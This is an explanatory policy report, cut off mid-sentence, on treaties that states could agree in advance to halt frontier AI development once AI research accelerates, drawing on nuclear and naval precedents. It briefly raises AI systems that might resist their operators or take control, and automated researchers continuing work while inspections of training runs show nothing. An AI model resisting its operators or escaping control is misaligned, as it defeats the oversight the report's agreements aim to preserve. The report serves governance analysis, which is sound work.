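# Pre-agreed conditional commitments between states as a substitute for crisis-time negotiation over AI

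## What the idea is and what problem it answers

A conditional commitment is a state's promise to take a specified action if a specified event occurs. For artificial intelligence, governments would agree now on which event would signal that AI progress has suddenly sped up, what each of them would do in response, and how they would check one another's compliance. The purpose is to avoid having to negotiate these terms from scratch during a crisis.

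### How AI progress could outrun diplomacy

The concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies train on very large computing clusters. These companies increasingly delegate the work of building better AI to their existing AI systems, which is called automated AI research. When each improved system speeds up work on its successor, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

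If the trend continues, it could end in a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds the research labour of millions of copies, but further advances get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. The estimates they cite, from three subfields of AI research, run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

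Both conditions are highly uncertain. Estimates of *r* rest on little data, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage could hold back any number of automated researchers. A single large training run can also take three months or more.

The acceleration that outsiders can observe so far is much smaller. The closest look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it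 drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Even so, the result substantially changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a company will have automated researchers that it would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

People who agree that powerful AI is near still disagree widely about what follows. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work people do) to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people). Cotra finds both terms slippery, and suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect artificial general intelligence soon but think the real world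 will be transformed only long after. Estimates of a takeoff's length range from days, which few people expect, to many years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, is a reasonable guide to how long a serious arms agreement takes.

| Event | Duration |
|---|---|
| Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first American draft (August 1965) to signature (July 1968) | about three years |
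| Bringing the treaty into force (March 1970) | nearly two more years |
| The Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) | thirteen days |
| From full automation of AI research to a tenfold pace, as Chan and colleagues calculate it | about a year and a half |
| Takeoff, across the whole range of estimates | days to years |

A year and a half is half the time it took to negotiate the nuclear treaty. If AI progress were ten times faster, three years of talks would span thirty years of progress at today's speed, so a text that diplomats drafted around the systems of the first month would be obsolete long before anyone signed it. Governments would also lose time before talks opened, because they would first have to notice the acceleration and agree that it was real. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR had to publish without most of the evidence it found most informative, which the company redacted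 to keep it from other developers. A rival government would start with less information. A takeoff of many months could therefore leave only weeks for bargaining.

In the Cuban missile crisis, two hostile governments did strike a bargain in thirteen days without a prepared agreement, but it was a narrow one. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would pledge not to invade the island and, privately, would take its own missiles out of Turkey. American aircraft had photographed the weapons, so both governments knew what they were bargaining over. Even then, they had to improvise the checking. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors onto the island, and the Americans ended up counting missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships, a method that would not work for AI training runs.

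Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and put those preparations into effect as evidence comes in. The preparations they recommend include tools for verifying agreements that do not yet exist.

### Two invented states

The worked examples that follow all use the same two invented states. State A leads in AI, and State B's best system today is about as good as A's was seven months ago. Each knows roughly where the other's large data centres are but much less about what runs inside them. Both governments fear, to some degree, losing control of the AI systems they are building. The numbers are illustrative.

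A seven-month lead is modest as long as both states move at the same speed. But suppose A, the leading state, automates its research first and moves at ten times today's pace while B continues at today's pace. After one month, A has made ten months of progress and B one, so the gap has grown from seven months to sixteen. After three months, it is thirty-four. B therefore has most reason to act before the gap widens, and A has reason to expect B to do so.

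Each government would be acting on its guess about the true numbers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, in which states misjudge each other. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so fear of a rival's breakthrough could be enough to prompt an attack. Miles Brundage sees the danger in the race itself, which rewards whoever cuts corners on safety. A and B face both problems. An agreed way of measuring progress would help with the misjudgement, and an agreed pause would help with the speed.

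### The five parts of a commitment

A complete conditional commitment has five parts. If the drafters leave one out, A and B will have to argue about it during the crisis. The sample clauses here are invented and much shorter than real ones would be.

1. The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the promised action into force. "The trigger occurs when the joint panel finds that AI systems do more than half of the research work at any developer in either state." Drafters could instead choose a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations that go into training a model.
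2. The response is the action that each state has promised to take once the panel declares the trigger. "Within 72 hours, each state halts every training run above the agreed size."
3. Verification is the means by which each state checks the other. "Inspectors who already work at the listed data centres confirm the halt on the first day." Verification is pre-positioned if the inspectors, records, sensors and access rights are in place before the trigger.
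4. The consequence of breach is what a state suffers for breaking its promise. "If inspectors report a forbidden run, agreed limits on chip sales to the offending state return after seven days unless both states vote to stop them." A clause of this kind, under which penalties come back automatically, is a snapback.
5. The end settles when the restrictions stop. "The halt expires after six months, or earlier if the panel certifies that new systems pass the agreed safety tests." The safety tests here are a relaxation condition, an agreed condition that loosens or ends the restrictions.

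Breakout time is how long a state that breaks the agreement needs to gain an advantage the others cannot undo. It determines how quickly inspectors must catch a breach and how quickly the penalty must follow. *AI breakout time*, an essay written shortly before a planned Trump–Xi summit in September 2026, takes the term from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, and applies it to a pause in AI development. If State A needed three months of secret training to put itself out of State B's reach, an inspection system that took four months to confirm a violation would be useless to B.

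None of the five parts guarantees that A will keep its word when the condition is met. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides prefer fails because both know that one of them will later have reason to break it.

### What sets it apart from a ban, a hotline or a threat

Some proposals would restrict AI development immediately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) believe that the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states put it into effect today, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist. A conditional commitment requires less of states at the start, since training continues as before until the trigger occurs. However, it adds the risk that the panel chooses a poor measurement or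 reads it late, in which case the takeoff may be well advanced before training stops.

A hotline lets leaders talk, but it doesn't settle what they will do. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after a crisis in which their messages took hours to arrive. A and B would want one too, but if that were all they had, they would still have to work out all five parts during the call.

A unilateral threat also has an if-then form, but the state being threatened has not agreed to its terms. For example, State A could announce that it will sabotage State B's data centres if B trains a model above a certain size. B gets no matching limit on A and no right to inspect A's data centres. If B thinks A is bluffing, or doubts that A would leave it alone if it complied, the threat may cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

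### From company policies to promises between states

The if-then form entered AI policy mainly through companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. These policies were meant to cope with a sudden breakthrough and to win support even from people who disagreed about whether one was coming. Until governments had written such rules, the paper asked the major companies to make "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safety measures if it finds specific dangerous capabilities in its systems.

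A few months later, Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) worked through an example. If a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must prevent consumers from easily getting that help, and must delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Such a commitment is attractive because someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never can both sign, since the sceptic gives up little beyond the cost of testing.

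The drawbacks a sceptic would point to are greater between states, because verification set up in advance requires money and reduced secrecy from the first day, whether or not the trigger ever occurs. Enforcement is also harder. Carnegie Endowment expected voluntary company promises to need the backing of regulators eventually, but States A and B have no regulator above them. In the meantime, it allowed companies to stop complying if a competitor outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. The same escape clause in a treaty would release A from its promise whenever some State C came close to doing so, which is when the promise would matter most.

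Proposals for states are slightly older than the company version. One from 2022 concerned a government with strong evidence (a probability above 75%) that a rival would be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government could accept this, threaten the rival, or seek an agreement before deployment, which the proposal presented as the least bad choice. The agreement's two main clauses would bar deployment until the developer could prove that the system was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals its makers intended, and settle what the system could be used for. The proposal left open whether the deploying state could make its promise believable. Talks would also start only after the government had received the warning, so the proposal relied on having two years to negotiate.

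With a conditional commitment, states negotiate their response before the warning comes. By late 2024 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory was arguing in TIME for a treaty of this type, with at least the United States and China as members. The proposal explicitly built on the *Science* paper. Signatories would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control, and government AI safety institutes would set that threshold.

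## Deciding what to settle in advance

Before A and B draft a trigger or a response, they must decide how much of the commitment to write now and how much to leave for the crisis. Five proposals for AI differ in how much they settle in advance. At one extreme, each government prepares its own staff and tools and negotiates a deal once the emergency has begun. At the other, a complete agreement is in force before anything goes wrong. The proposals also differ in whether anyone has promised to obey the text. This is separate from how much is written, since a government can draft fifty pages without committing to any of them or bind itself in one sentence.

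### Preparing to improvise

The plan that settles the least in advance comes from a 2026 essay for people who work on AI security. Its author expects that when a president takes superintelligence seriously, the situation will resemble the Cuban missile crisis far more than the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1962, about fifteen people made the main American decisions, with incomplete information and under pressure from rival factions. In the author's AI scenario, the president summons the heads of the AI companies and the top security advisers and asks whether the companies can slow down. Some answer that they have no good plan for doing so, because a competitor might undercut them.

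Governments then improvise for two to four weeks and reach an interim deal, which gives them about three months to negotiate a durable one. The interim deal would restrict the largest data centres so that nobody trains a model capable of recursive self-improvement. In the United States it would rest mostly on executive action and on a voluntary charter under which the leading companies check one another. Because the United States is ahead, it could start to slow down before China agreed, but the author does not want it to go far alone. Governments would monitor compliance with methods they already trust, such as satellites, spies and inspectors. Legislators and other countries would join later.

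The advance work therefore consists of preparing a memo for the emergency meeting that answers questions nobody can research in an afternoon. It would cover how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped, how well American agencies could detect a hidden project, what each side would do without a deal, and who would decide when the pause ends. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months, which is longer than the present gap, because a follower gains a good deal from studying and copying the leader. The author would prepare little else in advance because specialists are scarce. By the essay's count, fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying limits on frontier AI, and that number could grow a hundredfold or more once a government decides to act. Work that can wait should be left until government funding arrives, though specialists dispute whether this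 includes verification tools.

Suppose State A is already moving at ten times today's pace when the talks open. During two to four weeks of bargaining, it would make twenty to forty weeks of progress at today's pace, roughly five to nine months, and its lead would grow by almost as much. The author hopes to avoid this by stopping before recursive self-improvement begins, but that requires a leader who calls the meeting early. One reader replied that the most important preparation is making sure somebody in power does so. Each state's officials also write their own memo, so neither side learns which terms the other could accept until they meet in the first week of the crisis.

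### A promised pause with open terms

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, a sketch for the research organisation Forethought, adds a single binding element. The United States would promise now to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI reaches a defined threshold, and during that month it would host a convention to write the treaties the new situation requires. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had reached the threshold, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The delegates would offer input, but MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say. MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, where membership was partly a reward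 for wartime allies and, by this account, the Americans wrote almost all of the charter.

The threshold has to fall within a fairly narrow window. It should come before AI systems pose a serious risk of taking control, and before one country is so far ahead that other countries' threats, from withholding essential equipment to nuclear retaliation, no longer influence it. But it should be late enough that politicians can see what is approaching and AI systems can help the delegates think, which makes a month then worth more than a month today. MacAskill also values the drama of a fixed threshold, which turns a gradual acceleration into a single event that politicians and campaigners can organise around. Research institutes would have a reason to prepare texts beforehand, much as most of the work on a new country's constitution happens before the constitutional convention meets.

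MacAskill's agenda for the delegates includes limits on AI itself, new weapons of mass destruction, the ownership of resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings that might be able to feel.

MacAskill raises several objections to the plan, the most serious of which concerns speed. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, it may be far along before the delegates arrive. If it lasts many years, ordinary diplomacy can cope without a special convention. The plan therefore helps mainly if the takeoff lasts between some months and a few years. MacAskill thinks this is the most likely case and that a takeoff of days or weeks is very unlikely. He adds that if states agreed in advance, the pause could start automatically at the threshold.

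Starting the pause automatically would recover only part of the delay. Suppose A is moving at ten times today's pace, the panel takes three weeks to reach its finding, and the delegates take another two to assemble. If A pauses only when the convention opens, its lead over B grows from seven months to more than seventeen. If A pauses on the day of the finding, the lead grows to about thirteen. An automatic start would not remove the three weeks of deliberation, and the delegates would still have to fit that agenda into a month. MacAskill notes that they could extend the convention, but the promise covers only the first month, after which A could resume while B was still asking for more time.

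MacAskill gives two reasons why the leading state would make such a promise: a pause lowers the risk of theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attack, and leaders who are currently on top have reason to fear an upheaval that might unseat them. A state with a comfortable lead risks little, since A would still be six months ahead even if B cheated throughout the month. If A led by only a month or two, it would be risking most of its advantage, and MacAskill accepts that the plan might then fail. The treaties might also mean little if the United States soon held overwhelming power. One suggested remedy is for the convention to require all further development to take place in an international collaboration.

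### Letting safety institutes decide

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would bind every member in advance and leave the judgement of danger to specialists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out provisions for it. AI safety institutes, the public bodies several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Models above the threshold would undergo tests during development, at intervals the institutes approve, and their developers would face audits of their security and risk management. The institutes would have to satisfy themselves that a model posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or deliberate misuse. If they found that it did, member states would have to make sure its development paused. Ideally, the rules would also cover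 military projects.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* points out that governments can sign such a treaty without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. But the treaty would depend entirely on the institutes' judgement, and the tests they would rely on are immature. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The 2024 version of the proposal in TIME would have let developers continue if they could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it gave as the accepted safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of known components, but no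 comparable method exists for an AI system that might resist its operators.

It also matters which country's institute does the assessment. For security reasons, an institute may be able to closely examine only models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. State A's institute would then assess the model that gives A its lead, and B would have to trust the result. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together performed similar functions.

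A difference between the two versions of the treaty matters even more to A. The 2024 version would have halted potentially unsafe training in every member state, but the 2025 provisions, read literally, pause only the model that fails. Suppose A's newest model fails and A stops work on it. B's best system is seven months behind and passes, so B carries on without a pause. In about seven months B draws level, and its own model presumably fails too, but by then A has lost its whole lead. A's government can foresee this before it signs, as can A's institute before it reports a failure. Drafters can address this now by adding a clause that halts comparable work in every member state as soon as one model fails.

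### Complete texts, with and without signatures

The last two proposals both call for a nearly complete agreement on paper. They disagree about whether governments should adopt it before the crisis.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) regard enforceable limits as politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. They expect only a crisis to change that, so they recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" drafts that governments can adopt quickly when one comes. Before the crisis, states would align on a fixed core covering the scope, key obligations, wording, means of implementation and, in general terms, the management of compliance. When the crisis came, governments would add the modules that suited it, chosen from a set covering different sectors, actors and kinds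 of harm. The plan would rely on existing enforcement bodies as far as possible. States would leave political approval until last, along with the hardest questions, including enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty.

Some parts of the plan would take effect without waiting for that approval. Breaches of agreed red lines could set off narrow procedures, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon, and international organisations could activate their own protocols without a new treaty. Chatham House also wants governments to have domestic emergency powers that come into force automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI operations, subject to judicial limits. These powers are the most automatic part of the plan, but they create no commitments between states.

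Wilkinson and colleagues offer the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a precedent. In it, the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that had replaced ozone-damaging chemicals but warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were willing to agree, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with speeding up the agreement once governments were ready. Informal discussions alongside the official talks had let countries explore positions without committing themselves.

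Kigali's timeline is less encouraging for anyone planning for a takeoff. The United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed an HFC amendment in 2009, seven years before its adoption. Negotiators still bargained through the final night in Kigali over when different groups of developing countries would begin their cuts, and the amendment took effect only in January 2019. They also had a working treaty almost thirty years old, with its own fund and scientific panels, while A and B would start with much less. Kigali supports the claim that a draft saves work, but it offers little evidence on whether a draft can produce agreement in weeks.

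A crisis may also fail to make states willing to adopt a dormant draft. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new international banking rules, with Covid-19, which produced few lasting institutions despite its scale and urgency. In 2008, the major powers suffered similar harm, capable institutions already existed, experts agreed on what had happened, and a few bodies had the authority to act. In the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. A takeoff could fail to meet the first condition, shared harm. If A's systems advance rapidly without an accident, A will see this as a gain and B will see it as a threat, so B may be the only one that wants to adopt the draft.

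Scher and colleagues go furthest in the other direction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement has fifteen articles, each with commentary and historical precedents. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several models from 2025 exceed the upper limit. States would have to move any cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Other articles cover inspections, disputes, breaches and withdrawal. The restrictions would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, without a further trigger, and could last for decades.

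Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a state that plans to stop just short of the danger may overshoot. Delay also spreads chips more widely and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a system that can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run the system, which requires more invasive checks. This last reason is a serious objection to any conditional commitment triggered by automated AI research, because by then the dangerous system may already exist.

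Even so, the text allows for change. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body would update the definitions and thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to thirty days. Keeping those changes longer would require unanimous approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would also have to agree on any amendment and would hold a review conference every three years.

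Because the political will is missing, Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical path towards the agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and limited sharing of information. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would follow. The stages have no dates, and states advance as political will grows. If a takeoff began partway through, A and B would have a secure line and a list of each other's data centres, but neither would have promised to stop.

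The draft is also useful to people who reject an immediate ban, because its central clauses could serve as the response in a conditional commitment or as one of Chatham House's dormant texts. Scher and colleagues themselves want the measures ready for rapid adoption if world leaders become alarmed.

### Whether crisis talks can be avoided

The Chatham House plan and the essay on an interim deal both assume that governments will accept burdensome terms only when a crisis forces them to, and so will have to bargain during the crisis. Scholefield and colleagues, who want a treaty beforehand, admit that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. Even states that had already signed an agreement would probably negotiate again in a crisis. By then their leaders would know things the drafters could not have known, such as who was ahead and by how much, and whoever disliked the agreed terms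 would ask to reopen them. The states might also argue over whether the trigger had occurred as fiercely as they would have argued over the terms.

Supporters of advance agreement can accept most of this, because an agreement need only shorten the crisis talks and give them a better starting point. The bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis was reached quickly partly because it was narrow, and each question that A and B settle beforehand leaves them one fewer to negotiate. Officials who have already negotiated a draft also know what the other side can accept, even if their leaders insist on changing the draft.

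An advance agreement also determines what happens during the talks. Without one, training continues until both governments agree to stop, so A gains from every week of delay and has little reason to hurry. With an automatic halt, training stays paused until both governments agree on new terms, so A becomes the side that wants a quick settlement. A's leaders could still refuse to stop, but they would have to break a public promise, whereas without the agreement they would only have failed to reach a deal.

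MIRI replies that a lack of political will often looks permanent until a near miss or a surge of public concern suddenly changes it. That is a reason to have a text ready, but it also supports the Chatham House view that approval will come late. A conditional promise may be easier to obtain early, but some governments may sign only because they expect never to have to keep the promise. Leaders will therefore probably still negotiate during a crisis, but that is a poor reason to leave everything to crisis talks.

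### The trade-off between detail and flexibility

Drafters who settle more in advance save time in a crisis, but they have to guess what the crisis will look like. Numbers go out of date fastest. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the calculations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. If A and B set a limit of 10²⁴ calculations today and left it unchanged for three years, it would then permit models as capable as those that need 27 times as many calculations today. If a takeoff packed ten years of such progress into one, the factor would reach about 59,000 within that year. A single discovery can also make the limit obsolete. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

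Drafters can also prohibit the wrong activity. The sample response in the previous section halts every training run above an agreed size. In a takeoff, though, the AI systems doing the research are already trained, so they could keep improving algorithms while inspectors truthfully reported that no large run was under way. Other emergencies on Chatham House's list, such as a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, have little to do with training. A treaty written for a takeoff would help little in such cases, and leaders might waste days finding that out.

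Open terms avoid these mistakes but require more negotiation. Modules narrow the options, but two governments that have to choose among them in a crisis are still negotiating. Another compromise is a framework convention, a treaty with broad obligations that later protocols make specific. Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation that an AI convention should list its planned protocols at the outset, with deadlines for negotiating them, and should specify verification from the start. Deadlines matter because protocols can take years to agree and bring into force. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 but did not agree on binding cuts for rich countries until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which came into force only in 2005.

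Delegation is much quicker, provided that the experts' decisions stand. Under MIRI's draft, the director of the technical body could lower a threshold on the first day, but this emergency change would lapse after thirty days. If algorithms were improving at ten times their usual rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about two and a half in that time, and the new threshold would itself need revision. Either member of the council could block a replacement, so A and B would be bargaining again a month into the crisis.

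It makes sense to divide the terms by how quickly they will go out of date. Drafters can settle now who declares the trigger, which developers the promise covers and how long the first halt lasts, because these terms will probably look much the same in three years. Thresholds and lists of restricted techniques may last only months, so for these A and B can agree on who sets them and on a default that stays in force during any dispute. Questions such as how to share the benefits of AI, or what rules should follow the halt, can wait for the talks because they depend on facts nobody has yet.

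For A and B, whether training stops before or after the talks matters more than the length of the text. Suppose again that A is moving at ten times today's pace. If they start from nothing and take four weeks to agree on a halt, A's lead grows from seven months to about fifteen. If they already have a good draft and take one week to approve it, the lead grows to about nine. If training stops automatically when the trigger is declared, the lead stays where it was that day, however long the talks take. A one-sentence promise to stop automatically can save more time than a fifty-page draft that still needs approval, as long as the halt covers the right activities and A obeys it.

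| Proposal | Settled in advance | Left open | When restrictions begin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on an interim deal (2026) | Memos, familiar monitoring tools, a list of questions | All terms between the states | After two to four weeks of talks | Uses up the time in which the leader pulls away |
| MacAskill | A one-month American pause and a panel to declare the threshold | The treaties, verification and penalties | At the threshold, if the pause is automatic | Suits mainly a medium-speed takeoff |
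| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Membership, audits, the institutes' authority and the duty to pause | The threshold and the meaning of unacceptable risk | When the institutes find a model too dangerous | Immature tests, with each state's institute judging its own models |
| Off-the-shelf drafts (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Core obligations, wording and optional modules | Political approval, choice of modules and the hardest enforcement questions | When governments adopt the draft | The crisis may not make both sides willing |
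| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Nearly everything, including numerical limits | Technical updates and the exact conditions for lifting the limits | When the agreement takes effect | Neither major power is ready to sign |

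## Starting with incidents: the 1972 naval agreement and the US-China AI channel

An automatic halt is a lot to ask of two rivals in a first agreement. People who would start smaller often point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding. It consists largely of small conditional commitments. When two ships meet, each captain does what the navies agreed beforehand, without calling the capital for instructions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which could grow into something similar. How far the channel could move A and B towards a promised pause depends on what made the naval agreement work.

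### How two navies stopped colliding

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet crews trailed each other's ships at close range, cut across their bows, pointed guns at them and flew low over their decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against two Soviet destroyers on successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its crew. Some of this was deliberate harassment and some was bad seamanship, but the other side's commander could not be sure it wasn't the start of an attack.

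Washington proposed talks in 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, the same month that a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* and two Soviet sailors died. The talks ran from October 1971 to May 1972, when Richard Nixon was due in Moscow. According to a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, once Nixon announced the trip, Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, expected a deal because leaders want agreements to sign at summits. Four years passed between the first proposal and the signature, although both navies wanted much the same thing.

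The main rules are short:

- **Distance.** Ships stay well clear of each other, and a ship that is shadowing another keeps far enough away not to endanger or hamper it. The Soviet side wanted a fixed distance, the Americans did not, and the two never agreed on a number.
- **Signals.** Crews tell each other what they are about to do, using a shared code. In the American version, "UY2" means that a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises, and "ZL3" that it has received a signal but not understood it.
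- **Simulated attacks.** Crews do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots do not practise attacks on them or perform aerobatics above them.
- **Notice.** A navy that plans something dangerous to ships or aircraft on the high seas, such as a firing exercise, broadcasts a warning three to five days ahead.

The two navies did much of the work of maintaining the agreement in private. When a crew behaved dangerously, the other navy documented it and, in serious cases, contacted the offending navy through an attaché. Naval delegations also met every year without the press, alternating between Washington and Moscow. An American diplomat who attended two of these reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The U.S. Naval Institute article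 recounts that the meetings continued when the two governments had suspended all other contact between their militaries. After a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany in 1985, the US defense secretary postponed that year's review, but only from May to November.

How much the agreement reduced incidents is harder to establish. An often-repeated estimate is that serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty by the mid-1970s, but it depends on what each navy recorded and regarded as serious. The US Navy wrote in a 2008 instruction, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2009, that the agreement "greatly reduced friction" between the fleets. Relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s, which may have calmed captains even without the agreement.

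The agreement faced a harder test seventeen months after the signing, during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. About 150 American and Soviet naval vessels crowded into the Mediterranean, and Soviet ships shadowed the American carriers closely enough to strike them at short notice. On 25 October, American forces worldwide went to a higher state of alert. The two fleets did not clash. Both governments badly wanted to avoid a clash, so the agreement was not the only reason, but it gave the captains rules and signals that they would otherwise have had to work out during the crisis.

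The agreement did not stop two Soviet warships from deliberately bumping the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in the Black Sea in February 1988. The Americans had sailed within twelve nautical miles of the Crimean coast to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial waters peacefully. Moscow did not accept that foreign warships had that right there, and the Soviet crews radioed a warning before they struck. The agreement's rules were meant to prevent accidents, so they did little to restrain a government that had decided to collide. Because the agreement applies to the high seas, it also could not settle whose rules governed those waters. The two governments did that separately, in a joint statement in September 1989.

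### Why the agreement lasted, and how an AI pause differs

An American captain gave up almost nothing by keeping clear of a Soviet destroyer, and the rule protected his crew as much as the Soviet one. Breaches were also obvious, because a crew whose ship was rammed knew at once who had done it and usually had photographs. The two navies met constantly, so one that ignored the rules could expect the same treatment within weeks. The agreement also left the larger disputes alone, setting no limits on how many ships either side could build, what weapons they carried or where on the high seas they could sail.

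The 1972 agreement therefore never required either side to give up an advantage. Both navies went on shadowing each other and preparing to sink each other, though with more restraint. A pause in AI development would stop the leading state from extending its lead. If A were progressing at ten times B's pace, each month of a halt would deprive A of nine months of additional lead, measured at B's pace. Secret training also leaves no visible damage, as a collision between ships does, so B might learn of a breach only when A's next system appeared. The navies could discuss the previous year's bad behaviour at their annual review, but after a successful breach of an AI pause, a review might come too late to help B.

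The naval record is good evidence that hostile governments can keep promises for decades when those promises are easy to keep. Its value for AI is in the parts of a commitment that are similarly easy to keep: who calls whom, what the words mean, and how soon a warning must go out.

Even rules this practical need updating as technology changes. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American uncrewed aircraft in international airspace over the Black Sea, then struck it, and the Americans lost the aircraft. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. A later US-China memorandum has a similar gap. Under it, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but it has no rule against blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming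 its control link. The naval agreement was about half a century old when its wording failed in this way. AI changes much faster than naval technology, so A and B would probably need to revisit their definitions more than once a year.

### The weaker version between the United States and China

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It copied the yearly consultations and the confidentiality of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement but left out the signals. A group of Pacific navies produced a signalling code in 2000, and 21 of them, including China's, reaffirmed it in 2014. That year the US and Chinese defence ministries also signed a memorandum on safe encounters, which included the ban on simulated attacks, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft. On paper, these arrangements together cover much of what the 1972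 agreement did.

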